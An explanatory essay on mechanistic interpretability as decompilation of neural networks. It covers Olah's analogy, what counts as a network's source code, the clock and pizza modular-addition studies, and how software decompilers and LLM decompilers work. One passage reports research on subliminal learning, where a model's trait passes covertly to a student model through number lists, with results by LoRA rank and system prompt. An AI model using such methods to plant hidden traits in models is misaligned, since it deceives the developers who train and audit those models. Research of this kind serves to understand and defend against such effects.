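# Reverse-engineering neural networks as if they were compiled programs

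## Trained weights as a compiled program

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, a branch of AI research, study the numbers inside a trained neural network to try to work out how it computes its outputs. They often compare the network to a program that exists only in the form a machine runs, which they are trying to turn back into a form a person can read. The best-known statement of the comparison comes from Chris Olah, who has worked on the problem at Google Brain, OpenAI and Anthropic.

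### Source code, binaries and weights

Programmers write source code in languages such as C, with named variables, functions and comments. A processor cannot run source code, so a compiler translates it into a binary, a file of machine instructions for small operations such as loading a number from memory, adding two numbers, or jumping to another instruction if a result is zero. The compiler discards the variable names, the comments and much of the program's structure because the processor doesn't need them. A decompiler produces readable code from a binary, but it usually cannot recover the original source, only code that behaves the same. Decompilation is one part of reverse engineering, the wider work of finding out how a finished system works.

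A neural network also runs in small arithmetic steps. Its input is a list of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in a photograph. A neuron multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds up the products and a constant (the bias), and applies an activation function to the sum. A common activation function is ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. The result is the neuron's activation. Neurons are arranged in layers, and the activations of one layer are the inputs of the next. The weights, also called parameters, stay fixed while the network is in use, but the activations change with the input.

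Training, rather than a programmer, sets the weights of such a network, starting from random values. It runs the network on examples, measures the error and uses a procedure called gradient descent to shift every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. This cycle repeats, often millions of times.

A network's architecture is the layout of its layers and connections. A recurrent network processes a sequence one item at a time and carries a list of activations, its hidden state, from each step to the next. At every step, the same weights combine the old hidden state with the new item to produce the new hidden state, so any information the network retains about earlier items must be in the hidden state.

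A transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, handles text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words). *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes this process in terms of a running total for each token, called the residual stream. The stream starts as the token's embedding, a long list of numbers, and every layer takes its input from the stream and adds its result back in. Attention layers alternate with multilayer perceptron (MLP) layers. An attention layer contains several attention heads that work in parallel, each copying information from one token's stream to another's. Each head computes which tokens to copy from separately from what to copy. An MLP layer applies ordinary neurons to each token's stream separately. After the last layer, a final set of weights turns the stream into a score for every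 possible next token.

### Olah's correspondence

Olah (2022), in *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, an informal essay, matches the parts of the two subjects as follows.

| Regular computer programs | Neural networks |
|---|---|
| Reverse engineering | Mechanistic interpretability |
| Program binary | Network parameters |
| Virtual machine, processor or interpreter | Network architecture |
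| Program state, memory | Layer representation, activations |
| Variable, memory location | Neuron, feature direction |

A binary and a set of parameters are both fixed, and each fully determines what happens on any input once the right machine runs it. For a binary that machine is the processor, and for parameters it is the architecture. Machine instructions written for one type of processor are meaningless on another, and a file of weights does nothing until an architecture specifies which numbers to multiply together.

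A program's memory corresponds to a network's activations, since both change during a run. The likeness is fairly close in a transformer, where information that one layer adds to the residual stream stays there unless a later layer removes it. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some neurons and attention heads perform this kind of "memory management" by subtracting what earlier layers added, but they offer this only as a suggestion.

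A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as a curve at some place in an image. Sometimes one neuron's activation tracks the property, but it can also take a weighted combination of several neurons. Researchers call such a combination a direction because one can plot a layer's activations as a point in a space with one axis per neuron. For a layer with three neurons, the space is three-dimensional, and "the first neuron plus half the third" is a direction in it.

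Olah admits that "feature" is hard to define satisfactorily. If a feature must be a property that people can put into words, a network cannot have features that people don't understand, which seems wrong. If any function of the input counts, "car or cat" is as good a feature as "car". He prefers to define features as the independent units that a network's representation breaks down into, but concedes that this definition is fuzzier.

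### Why the variables matter so much

Olah's case for taking the comparison seriously starts from a problem that any explanation of a network faces. It is hard to know what a network does in general, because it has too many possible inputs to test. The space of possible inputs grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, which is known as the curse of dimensionality. A function of 100 binary variables has 2<sup>100</sup> possible inputs, about 10<sup>30</sup>, and a machine that tried a billion every second would need some 40 trillion years to test them all. The problem is even worse for a network that takes photographs, which have far more than 100 pixels.

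People who reverse engineer software face the same numbers and often succeed. Suppose the function with 100 inputs turns out to be

```
return sum(inputs) > 50
```

This line determines the output in every case, so the reader does not need to test any. Code is a finite description of a program's behaviour, and Olah points out that a network's parameters are one too, "if we can somehow understand them". The largest language models had hundreds of billions of parameters when he wrote, but compiled operating systems are also very large, and people have often managed to understand such programs eventually.

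Researchers can also deal with the curse of dimensionality by studying toy networks with only a few inputs, or by studying how a network behaves close to a single input. Saliency maps do roughly the latter, marking the parts of one image that most affected the output. Neither approach explains how a large network behaves across its full range of inputs. A more appealing approach is to consider only realistic inputs, which are a tiny part of all possible inputs. Olah once put a good deal of work into this idea, but he now argues that realistic inputs still vary in an enormous number of ways, since an arbitrary object could enter any photograph from any side.

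Even with the description, a reader can't interpret a statement like `y = x + 5`, the essay's example, without knowing what x and y are. Someone with only a binary doesn't have the variable names, and first has to work out where each variable begins and ends in memory, which is one long row of bytes. For example, four neighbouring bytes with the values 72, 105, 33 and 0 are "Hi!" and an end marker when read as text, but 2,189,640 when read as a single whole number in the byte order that most desktop processors use. An instruction that adds 1 to whatever is stored there makes sense if the bytes are a number, but makes little sense if they are text.

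A weight in a network describes how one activation affects a later one, so it too has no meaning on its own. In the talk *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability*, Olah shows this with the image classifier InceptionV1. A small grid of weights connects two of its neurons, with one weight for each relative position in the image. By itself, the grid is just a pattern of positive and negative numbers. It makes sense once one knows that the earlier neuron detects dog heads facing right and the later one detects a dog's head together with its neck. The positive weights lie on the side of the neck where the head should be.

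For Olah, all this makes dividing activations into separately understandable pieces "arguably" the central task. He makes an exception for transformers that have attention layers but no MLP layers. Their operations are linear enough to be described entirely in terms of the network's inputs and outputs, much as some functions can be described by their arguments and return value alone. Most networks can't be described this way. Olah grants that modularity, a division into parts with separate jobs, also helps make a system understandable, but he considers it less important. He thinks a program written as one giant function is merely difficult to understand, while one whose memory does not divide into coherent variables "seems terrifying".

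### A network small enough to read

The whole procedure fits into a network with two inputs, x and y, two ReLU neurons and one output. It has six weights (and no biases):

```
a = ReLU( 1*x - 1*y )
b = ReLU(-1*x + 1*y )
output = 1*a + 1*b
```

The list of weights 1, −1, −1, 1, 1, 1 plays the role of the binary. Running the network on x = 7 and y = 3 gives a = 4, b = 0 and an output of 4. Swapping the inputs gives a = 0, b = 4 and the same output. These runs suggest a pattern but don't show what the network does with any other pair of numbers.

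To read the weights, one has to say what a and b are. The first neuron's activation is the amount by which x exceeds y, or zero if it does not. The second neuron's activation is the amount by which y exceeds x, or zero. Both cannot be above zero at once, so adding them gives the size of the gap, whichever way it runs. If x is at least y, the output is x − y, and otherwise it is y − x. In other words:

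```
return abs(x - y)
```

The line is correct for every pair of numbers, including pairs nobody has tested. It omits the exact weights, since doubling the four input weights and halving the two output weights gives a different set of six that decompiles to the same line. It also omits what x and y stand for. If they are today's and yesterday's temperatures, the network measures how much the temperature has changed, but no one could work that out from the six weights.

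(The absolute value is not an idle choice of function. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, trained small networks in which circuits for computing it appear, packed together in a less legible way than here.)

We could just as well write the answer as "if x > y, return x − y; otherwise return y − x". Together, the two versions contain the three kinds of thing a reverse engineer hopes to recover. a and b are variables. `abs` is a function, a computation with a specific job that a program can use in more than one place. The "if" is control flow, which determines which steps run, in what order and how often.

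### How the comparison spread

Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, gave an early second-hand account of the idea in *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (2019), warning that the wording was his own interpretation. According to Hubinger, Olah had in mind "something like a reverse compilation process" that would turn a network into code people could understand. The code might be as long as the entire Linux kernel, but it would be faithful to the network, whereas most other interpretability work aimed to approximate what a network does in particular cases.

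Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) began the Circuits thread, a series of articles on InceptionV1, with *Zoom In*. They proposed that features are the basic units of neural networks and that weights connect features into circuits, small subgraphs from which one can read an algorithm. Their clearest example is a neuron that detects curves. It receives positive weights from simpler curve detectors of similar orientation, arranged along the shape of the curve, and negative weights from detectors of the opposite orientation.

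In slides from the same year, *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, Olah presented the network as a code listing full of unknowns, with lines such as `is_curve = ???` and `is_car = ???`. He reported that his team understood about 3,000 of roughly 10,000 neurons quite well, but that no one yet fully understood any non-trivial network.

For *Curve Circuits* (2021), the group also used the algorithm they had read from the weights to build curve detectors from scratch. Across a range of curve sizes and orientations, these handmade neurons approximated the ones the network had learned. Days later, Voss, Cammarata and colleagues (2021) made the first explicit version of the comparison in the series. In *Visualizing Weights*, they likened weights to compiled assembly instructions and neurons to registers, the small slots in which a processor holds the values it is working on. They used pictures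 of what excites a neuron as variable names. By the end of 2021, the Anthropic group had applied the idea to transformers, and Olah's essay followed in June 2022.

The comparison to compiled programs began as an intuition and is now used to define the field. Neel Nanda's widely read *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary* defines mechanistic interpretability as reverse engineering networks from learned weights to human-interpretable algorithms, and compares this to recovering source code from a binary. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025), a review by researchers from many institutions, is a little more general. It gives the same three steps for reverse engineering "an engine, a piece of software, or a neural network": break the object into parts, describe what each part does, and test the descriptions.

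### Where the comparison might fail

Olah himself points out a gap in the analogy in his talk. In ordinary software, people start from goals or a design document, write source code and compile it. In machine learning, they start from a training objective and go straight to the parameters, and "there was never anything like source code in the middle". A decompiler tries to recover source code that somebody wrote, so it is not obvious what a decompiler for networks would try to recover, unless the training data count as the source.

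The computation also may not divide into parts that can be understood separately. Each of the two neurons in the example above had one function, but Olah and colleagues found a neuron in InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. The usual suspected cause is superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has neurons by using overlapping directions. Each feature is then spread over many neurons, and a neuron helps represent many features. If a neuron that responds to five features connects to another that responds to five, the single weight between them combines 25 connections that can't be examined separately. Olah thinks much of the field's usefulness depends on solving this problem.

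Finally, nobody wrote the weights with a purpose in mind. A person who takes apart a payroll program can guess that some routine computes a tax, because payroll programs have to. Sharkey and colleagues stress that a network's abilities are "not designed by humans"; developers design only the training process. Their example is a small transformer that learned modular addition, the arithmetic of clock faces. A person would add the numbers and subtract 12 if the total exceeded 12. The transformer learned a method based on Fourier transforms, which break a signal into waves, and the researchers understood it only in retrospect.

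## What would count as a network's source code

As Olah points out, nobody wrote source code for a neural network, so researchers must decide what to recover before they can choose a method.

### Three answers

Andrej Karpathy gave the best-known answer in his essay *Software 2.0* (2017), written while he was head of AI at Tesla. He calls hand-written code Software 1.0 and neural networks Software 2.0. He argues that the source code of Software 2.0 is usually the dataset, which defines the desired behaviour, and the architecture, which gives a rough skeleton whose details the weights fill in. Training compiles the dataset into the binary, the finished network. A full list would also include the loss, the formula that measures the network's error during training. Karpathy mentions it only in passing, as an "evaluation criterion".

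Karpathy later added Software 3.0. In his 2025 talk *Software Is Changing (Again)*, he argues that large language models are a new kind of computer that people program by writing prompts in English. *Karpathy's Software 3.0 Playbook*, a summary of his later views, describes the model as the interpreter and its context window (the text it has in front of it) as the program. This moves the weights to a different row of Olah's table. In an image classifier they correspond to a binary, but in a prompted language model they are closer to the machine that runs the program. Anyone can read the prompt, but reading it doesn't explain what the model will do with it. No manual describes how the model interprets prompts, so finding out why one works still requires studying the weights.

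Most people in mechanistic interpretability instead take the source to be an algorithm that nobody wrote but that the weights carry out. The line `return abs(x - y)`, recovered earlier from six weights, is source code in this sense.

Another view is that a network has no source code, only descriptions that are each useful for some purpose, much as temperature and pressure describe a gas without mentioning its atoms. Lillicrap and Kording (2019) report in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* that many neuroscientists expect to find such "mid-level" descriptions of the brain. Lillicrap and Kording are doubtful because brain cells, unlike the atoms of a gas, are not interchangeable.

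Karpathy's answer has the big advantage that the source code he describes exists. If he is right, interpretability researchers are decompiling programs whose developers already have the source. So it seems worth checking whether people can use a dataset the way they use source code. They read source code to predict what a program will do, edit it to change the program, and expect it to determine what the compiler produces.

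### Reading the training data

Subliminal learning, an effect Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025, is a problem for anyone who hopes to read a dataset this way. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) describe and repeat the procedure in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. Experimenters tell one language model, the teacher, that it loves cats. They have it continue lists of three-digit numbers and discard any output that contains anything except numbers and separators. Then they train another model, the student, on the remaining lists, without the instruction about cats. When they ask the student for its favourite animal, it sometimes gives an answer like "Purrfect! Cats, of course!"

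Nobody could predict this from reading 10,000 lists of numbers. The dataset is long, and whatever carries the preference doesn't look like a preference to a human reader.

The effect is fragile, however. Nief and colleagues found it with LoRA, a training method that freezes the original weights and learns a small correction to them, with a size set by a parameter called the rank. The effect was strongest at middling ranks and disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a conversation. With wolves as the favourite animal, the model named wolves in 8.9% of its answers before training. After training at rank 32 with the Qwen model's default system prompt, the figure was 50.4% under the same prompt but only 12.9% with no system prompt. Telling the model in both training and testing that it was Claude, made by Anthropic,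 raised the figure to 74.4%.

This makes subliminal learning a poor way to covertly give a model traits, but it doesn't make the dataset any easier to interpret. At rank 2, the same kind of data with the same default prompt gave 1.0% instead of 50.4%. A reader would need to know the rank and the prompt as well as the lists, and even then could only find the result by running the training.

A defender of Karpathy could fairly reply that the lists are more like a patch than a program. They modify a model that had already learned from a huge body of text, and a patch makes little sense without the file it applies to. But adding that text hardly helps the reader. Ordinary source code can mislead people too, and bugs often go unnoticed for years. Still, a patient reader can follow a C program line by line and work out its output, because the language has rules for what each line does, and there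 are no comparable rules for what one training example does to a network.

### The preferred form for making changes

Free-software developers had to define source code because their licences oblige people to share it. The GNU General Public License (GPL), which covers the Linux kernel and much other software, defines it as "the preferred form of the work for making modifications to it" in both version 2 (1991) and version 3 (2007). This definition depends on which form people would choose to edit, not on who wrote the work or whether anyone understands it.

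Karpathy's examples support treating either the training data or the weights as source code. In 2017 he noted that when a network fails on rare cases, its developers add more labelled examples instead of writing code. He imagined a version of GitHub (the site where programmers share and edit code) whose repositories are datasets and whose commits, or recorded edits, are changes to the labels. In his 2025 talk, he described Hugging Face, where people share trained models, as the GitHub of Software 2.0 and a LoRA correction to an image generator's weights as a commit. Which form people prefer seems to depend on the change they want. People who want a model to draw in a new style will start from the weights, because training from scratch costs far more, but they need the training data if they want to know what the model would be like without part of it.

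The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, tried to settle what counts as source code for AI in version 1.0 of its Open Source AI Definition, published in October 2024. The definition, which adapts the GPL's idea of source code, requires developers to release the weights and the code for training and running the system. They must also describe the training data in enough detail for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system, but they need not release the data.

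Some members of Debian, a volunteer project that produces a free operating system, disliked that exception. Debian's main archive accepts only software that meets the Debian Free Software Guidelines, which require source code. In the thread *Concerns regarding the "Open Source AI Definition" 1.0-RC2* (2024) on a Debian mailing list, one participant called the proposed definition "a substantial weakening" of those guidelines. In April 2025 the developer Mo Zhou proposed a stricter rule, which appears in Debian's *General Resolution* (2025) on AI models. It would have excluded from the main archive any model without its original training data or training program, even if the model had a free licence.

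Debian's backgammon program, gnubg, comes with neural network weights. Pappacoda (2025), in *why you cannot apt install an llm yet*, quotes gnubg's former maintainer, Russ Allbery, who admits that these weights have no source code under the strict definition and that he gave this little thought at the time. In the thread *Non-LLM example where we do not in practice use original training data* (2025), Clint Adams observed that the main archive seemed to hold many such models, in apparent violation of Debian's own rule.

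A new release of the audio codec Opus contained a model in the form of C files generated by a program, as its maintainer explained in Debian's *ML-policy in action?* (2024). A compiler accepts these files, and they have the right extension, but they are lists of weights that nobody would edit by hand. The training code and about 80 GB of datasets were public.

Language models are far larger. Stefano Zacchiroli argued in Debian's *A Different Take on AI* (2025) that the preferred form of a good language model includes its dataset, which Debian couldn't practically distribute even if every word of it were free. Rebuilding a model is also hard, because even fairly trivial ones take dozens of hours to train on graphics processors, as a developer working on software that runs language models pointed out in Debian's *Full open source datasets for testing and benchmarking?* (2025).

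The project never voted on the rule. Zhou withdrew it in May 2025, writing in Debian's *withdrawing Proposal A* (2025) that the community was "underprepared" to decide. Debian did vote on AI in August 2026, but its *General Resolution* (2026) concerns contributors who use AI tools in their own work. The winning text neither endorses nor prohibits such tools, and it leaves the status of models without training data unchanged.

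The GPL's definition of source code works well for hand-written programs because the form people prefer to edit is also the form they can read. But people fine-tune a network's weights without understanding them, and add training examples without knowing what each one will do. So even if Debian had settled on either weights or training data as the source, an interpretability researcher would have gained little. One message to a Debian list (2025) made roughly this argument about weights, saying that they are good enough for some modifications but serve none of the other purposes of source code.

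### The clock and the pizza

The remaining question is whether the dataset and architecture determine which program training produces. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers to add two numbers modulo 59, using the clock arithmetic described earlier. One network had ordinary attention, while the other had its attention fixed to a constant so that the attention could not respond to the input. Both learned to answer every sum correctly, but Zhong and colleagues concluded that the two networks used different algorithms.

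Both networks begin by placing the numbers around a circle. On a clock with 12 hours, each number takes up 30 degrees, so 10 sits at 300° and 3 at 90°. The clock algorithm adds the two angles to get 390°, which is the same position as 30°, where 1 sits. Adding angles requires multiplication, because cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y, and attention can do this multiplication.

The pizza algorithm takes the midpoint of the two positions instead. The midpoint of 10 and 3 lies inside the circle, in the direction of 15°. The numbers 6 and 7 also add up to 1, and their midpoint lies at 195°, directly across the centre. The midpoints of all pairs that add up to 1 fall on this line, which runs through the middle of two opposite pizza slices. Doubling either angle gives 30°, the position of 1. The network can approximate the doubling with absolute values, since |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos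 2t. Two ReLU neurons can compute an absolute value, as in the six-weight network above.

Each algorithm produces a score (a logit) for every candidate answer c, and the network picks the highest:

```
clock:  score(c) = cos(w*(a + b - c))
pizza:  score(c) = |cos(w*(a - b)/2)| * cos(w*(a + b - c))
```

Here w is 2πk/p, where p is the number of positions on the circle and k is a whole number that sets how far apart neighbouring numbers are. With p = 12 and k = 1, the scores are as follows.

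| Sum | Clock: right answer | Clock: next number up | Pizza: right answer | Pizza: next number up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 + 7 = 1 | 1 | 0.87 | 0.97 | 0.84 |
| 10 + 3 = 1 | 1 | 0.87 | 0.26 | 0.22 |
| 1 + 7 = 8 | 1 | 0.87 | 0 | 0 |

The clock algorithm gives the right answer the same lead for every pair of inputs, but under the pizza algorithm that lead shrinks as the two inputs move apart. It vanishes when they are opposite each other, because their midpoint is then the centre of the circle and has no direction. The trained network compensates by using several circles with different values of k. When Zhong and colleagues restricted it to one circle, it got 32.8% of the sums right. With the inputs reduced to a single circle, the pizza formula accounted for about 99% of the variation in this network's scores, and the clock formula for about 75%.

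This does not by itself refute Karpathy, since the two networks differ in architecture, which is part of what he counts as source code. Zhong and colleagues also trained networks with intermediate amounts of attention. As they increased the attention, the networks switched fairly sharply from pizza to clock, at a point that depended on the network's width. The architecture therefore has a good deal of influence on which algorithm a network learns. But they report that random starting values matter too, and only about a third of the one-layer networks that solved the task arranged the numbers in circles.

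Compilers also turn one source file into different binaries, depending on their settings, and the file is still source code. For modular addition, the whole dataset can be written as `(a + b) % 59`, which predicts every answer that either network gives. But this line doesn't explain why one of them gives a particular answer with low confidence, or predict what will break if a neuron is removed.

More recent work disputes that there were two algorithms. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) argues that clock and pizza networks both carry out an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem, which identifies a number from its remainders. (For example, 8 is the only number below 15 that leaves 2 when divided by 3 and 3 when divided by 5.) In *On the geometry and topology of representations*,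 Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) re-examined the two networks that Zhong and colleagues had published. They grouped the first-layer neurons by the circle they respond to and looked at each group's activations together. The activations formed the same flat disc in both networks. They also proved that the clock cannot arise under certain assumptions about the neurons, and found that hundreds of trained networks fit those assumptions. They conclude that the clock circuit "does not occur naturally in practice".

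The newer analysis is based on many more networks, and it casts doubt on the clock as an account of what ordinary attention learns. The two original networks still differ, scoring 99% and 33% on one of the measures that Zhong and colleagues used, which compares how the output responds to small changes in each of the two inputs. Part of the disagreement is about how much detail belongs to an algorithm, and programmers disagree in the same way over whether two versions of a sorting routine are "the same". Anyone trying to recover a network's algorithm has to specify the level of detail, and even then more than one program may fit.

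### The recipe as the shortest description

Lillicrap and Kording defend something close to Karpathy's answer for a different reason. They think people can only understand what they can describe briefly. Fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognize objects, but the trained network consists of millions of weights. Those lines include the architecture, the loss and the learning rule. There is too much training data to include there or for anyone to take in, but one can at least specify which data were used.

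Lillicrap and Kording's argument depends on whether a trained network has a shorter description. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, but a player who follows three rules will never lose. Nobody knows a comparable set of rules for Go, and Lillicrap and Kording think any short list would leave out much of what a strong player knows. Knowledge of everyday objects is also hard to condense. Balloons are made of rubber or foil, and children and clowns often hold them, but no general principle implies either fact. If a network has learned thousands of such facts, its description has to include them. They add that, when they wrote, researchers could not easily compress networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, below about 100,000 parameters, and that even the compressed versions were unreadable.

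This seems a good reason to expect that the decompiled source of a language model would be very long. It is a weaker reason to accept the recipe as a substitute, because the recipe doesn't explain how the network produces any particular behaviour. Lillicrap and Kording concede that nobody can explain how such a network tells a cat from a dog, except by pointing at the weights. The same 100 lines would equally describe a network that made the distinction by looking at the background. *Convolutional Neural Networks as a Model of the Visual System* (2020) adds that a description that includes all of ImageNet is hardly compact, and suggests that shorter descriptions of the trained network may still be found, since only certain sets of weights work well.

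Lillicrap and Kording don't rule this out either. They imagine an "intermediate language" in which people could write a strong image classifier without training it. In 2021, Olah's group wrote curve detectors by hand for InceptionV1, but these are one small part of the network, still a long way from a whole classifier.

### What the designers wanted

The weights can contain an algorithm that nobody intended. Developers express their intentions mostly through the data and the loss, and a loss specifies what to reward, not how to achieve it. As Karpathy puts it, the programmer sets a goal, such as winning at Go, and a search finds a program that meets it, but afterwards it is "very hard to tell how" the program works. Zhong and colleagues, for example, rewarded their networks for correct sums but didn't specify that the networks should use circles to compute them.

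This matters because reverse engineers rely heavily on the designer's intentions. In his 1990s essay *Cognitive Science as Reverse Engineering*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett describes engineers who take apart a competitor's product and ask why a wire is so thick or why there is a second layer of insulation. They assume the design is good until they have evidence against it. Dennett thinks this assumption is useful in biology too, but needs more care there. Human engineers tend to give each part one job and insulate it from the rest, because they worry about side effects they haven't foreseen. Natural selection has no foresight, so it doesn't take this precaution, and one part can end up with several jobs. Gradient descent is similar in this respect, since it reduces the error whether or not the result is tidy, so one would expect parts like the neuron that responds to cat faces and cars.

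A part of a network may also have no function. In *Interpretability Creationism* (2023), the AI researcher Naomi Saphra criticizes studying only the finished network, which she compares to explaining animals without evolution. A feature that looks important may be left over from early in training, when it was useful, or may be a side effect of something else. She recommends also studying how networks develop during training.

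The pizza network may contain leftovers of this kind. Besides its three main circles, Zhong and colleagues found three more, whose spacing brings opposite numbers close together and so covers the pairs on which the main circles are weakest. These extra circles played little part in the network's final answers, although their coverage makes them look like a backup system. The main circles alone gave 99.7% accuracy, and the extra ones alone gave only 16.7%. Zhong and colleagues conjecture that the extra circles formed early in training, when the network needed them, and that later training mostly pruned them without erasing them from the embeddings.

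## How software is reverse-engineered and which methods carry over

People who reverse engineer software usually load the binary into a tool such as Ghidra, IDA or Binary Ninja, which turns it into rough C code, and work from that instead of the raw bytes. So anyone who wants to borrow their methods has to look at what the tool does as well as what the people do.

### One function through a decompiler

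*SoK*, a review of source code recovery (Kohli, Lee and colleagues, 2026), describes a similar series of stages in most of these tools. The short function below, which counts the days that were warmer than some limit, is enough to show them. The programmer has defined `celsius` as another name for `int`, C's usual type for whole numbers.

```
/* Count the days warmer than the limit. */
int warm_days(celsius *temp, int days, celsius limit) {
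    int count = 0;
    for (int d = 0; d < days; d++)
        if (temp[d] > limit)
            count++;
    return count;
}
```

A compiler for the x86-64 processors in most PCs might turn this into 28 bytes. The first stage, disassembly, translates the bytes into instructions by the rules in the processor's manual. For example, the bytes 83 C0 01 mean "add 1 to the register `eax`". Instructions vary in length, so a disassembler that starts at the wrong byte gets a different list. Here the right list is:

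```
     mov  eax, 0
     mov  ecx, 0
L1:  cmp  ecx, esi
     jge  L3
     cmp  [rdi + rcx*4], edx
     jle  L2
     add  eax, 1
L2:  add  ecx, 1
     jmp  L1
L3:  ret
```

(`ecx` is the lower half of `rcx`, and L1 to L3 stand for addresses.)

Next, the decompiler lifts the instructions into an intermediate form, a simpler language that is the same for every type of processor. A `cmp` instruction compares two numbers and the jump after it acts on the result, so each pair becomes a single line:

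```
     eax = 0
     ecx = 0
L1:  if ecx >= esi goto L3
     if memory[rdi + 4*ecx] <= edx goto L2
     eax = eax + 1
L2:  ecx = ecx + 1
     goto L1
L3:  return
```

Data-flow analysis then follows each value from where the code sets it to where the code uses it. This function uses `rdi`, `esi` and `edx` without setting them first, so their values must come from its caller. Compilers for Linux follow a calling convention that passes a function's first three arguments in those registers and returns the result in `eax`. The decompiler therefore infers that the function takes three arguments and returns the value in `eax`.

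Reverse-engineering a program also requires working out its variables and types. The code uses `rdi` as an address and steps through memory from there 4 bytes at a time, which suggests an array of 4-byte numbers. The numbers are signed, because the code uses the jumps `jge` and `jle`, which are for numbers that may be negative. The processor has other jumps for numbers that can't be negative.

The code still jumps around, and the structuring stage replaces the jumps with loops and conditions. The jump back to L1 makes a loop, with a test at the top that ends it. The jump to L2 skips one addition, which makes an `if`. Finally, the decompiler prints the result as C:

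```
int sub_401000(int *a1, int a2, int a3) {
    int v1 = 0;
    int v2 = 0;
    while (v2 < a2) {
        if (a1[v2] > a3)
            v1 = v1 + 1;
        v2 = v2 + 1;
    }
    return v1;
}
```

The decompiled code gives the same answers as the original. The decompiler rebuilt the array, the arguments, the loop and the condition from evidence in the instructions. It could not recover the comment or the names, and it lost the `celsius` type because `celsius` and `int` compile to identical instructions. The `for` loop became a `while` loop for the same reason. A reader can tell that the function counts the items above a threshold, but would need the rest of the program to know whether the items are temperatures or exam marks.

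Real binaries are messier because an optimizing compiler may repeat a loop's body several times to save jumps, copy one function into another, or delete code that has no effect. When the structuring stage finds no familiar pattern, it leaves a `goto` in the output. Katz, Ruchti and Schulte wrote in *Using Recurrent Neural Networks for Decompilation* (2018) that such code is hard for people to read and for tools to analyze, because programmers don't write that way.

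### Guessing what the compiler threw away

Nobody can compute the lost names, but a model trained on a lot of C can guess them. Katz and colleagues treated decompilation as translation and trained a recurrent network on snippets of C paired with their compiled bytes. Such pairs are easy to produce by compiling open-source code. Newer systems use large language models to translate assembly directly or to clean up a traditional decompiler's rough C.

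Researchers usually score these systems by re-executability, which *CoDe-R* (2026) defines as the share of functions whose recovered code compiles and passes tests. *SK2Decompile* (2025), which recovers the structure first and then the names, reports about 70% on one collection of short programming exercises and 60% on another. For a broader comparison, Kohli and colleagues compiled 500 C functions for nine types of processor at five optimization levels, with and without the names that compilers can leave in a binary, producing 45,000 samples.

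| System | Input | Compiles and can be called | Passes the tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent4Decompile | Rough C | 64% | 58% |
| FidelityGPT | Rough C | 47% | 35% |
| SK2Decompile | Rough C | 53% | 33% |
| LLM4Decompile | Rough C | 42% | 26% |
| DeGPT | Rough C | 30% | 25% |
| SCCDEC | Assembly | 18% | 7% |
| LLM4Decompile | Assembly | 14% | 5% |
| Nova | Assembly | 9% | 3% |

SK2Decompile's 33% is well below the figures its developers reported, but this test used different functions and mostly different processors. It also used Ghidra's output, while the developers had trained SK2Decompile on IDA's. Agent4Decompile does better partly because it compiles and runs its drafts and then repairs them.

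These scores can probably be improved. Agent4Decompile used an open model with 31 billion parameters, and in a separate experiment, moving from a 12-billion to a 31-billion-parameter model raised the pass rate by 37%. However, the 500 functions come from a public collection that the models may have seen in training, which could have inflated the scores. The systems also depend heavily on the language being C. When Kohli and colleagues asked a model to recover functions in their original language, it passed the tests for 47% of the C functions but only 1–13% of those in C++, Go, Rust, Fortran and Ada.

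Passing a few tests does not make two functions equivalent, and fluent code can hide errors. *When LLM Decompilers Recompile More and Preserve Less* (2026) reports that as the output compiled more often, it behaved less like the original. It traces many of the failures to types, constants and function calls that the models made up. Names are even harder to check. A language model might call the example function `count_above_limit`, which would be reasonable, or `count_passing_marks`, which would be wrong even though the function would still pass every test.

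### How people read a binary

Votipka, Rabin and colleagues (2019), in *An Observational Investigation of Reverse Engineers’ Processes*, interviewed 16 experienced reverse engineers, some who looked for security flaws and others who analysed malware. Each chose a program they had recently worked on and repeated the work on a shared screen while the interviewer asked about their decisions. The interviews lasted 70 minutes on average, though the original jobs took from several hours to weeks.

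All 16 participants wanted a rough overview of the program first. Fifteen typically began by listing its text strings and its calls to outside libraries, which keep their names even when all other names have been removed. One participant started the program, saw a pop-up about the free version's limited features, and searched the binary for the pop-up's text because the licence check was likely to be nearby.

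They then skimmed the functions that looked promising for recognizable patterns, and ran small experiments when they had a specific question. Thirteen ran the program under chosen conditions, mostly in a debugger, which can pause a program and show its memory. Some compared the program with another implementation. One suspected that a piece of malware used the Blowfish cipher, so he ran the malware and a public version of Blowfish on a file of zeros to see whether the outputs matched.

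Nine participants read code line by line when the alternatives were too much trouble, but the researchers never saw anyone read more than 50 lines. One participant had started reading this way when he noticed a loop that filled an array with the numbers 0 to 51. He concluded that the array represented a deck of cards and stopped reading.

A study of 16 people can't show how common any of these habits are, and people who repeat a finished job probably leave out some dead ends. But Itay Yona, an expert in reverse engineering software and hardware, described the same general approach in a call with Neel Nanda, who published his notes as *Analogies between Software Reverse Engineering and Mechanistic Interpretability*. According to Nanda, Yona tries to understand as much as he can while translating as few instructions as possible. He first runs the program on many inputs, guesses what it might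 be doing inside, and looks for inputs that would distinguish between his guesses.

To find the relevant code, the reverse engineer looks for telltale patterns. Suppose a program opens compressed images. Decompression involves a lot of multiplication of fractional numbers, which is unusual elsewhere. If the image-loading code calls a block that does this, he can infer that the block is very likely the decompressor before reading it.

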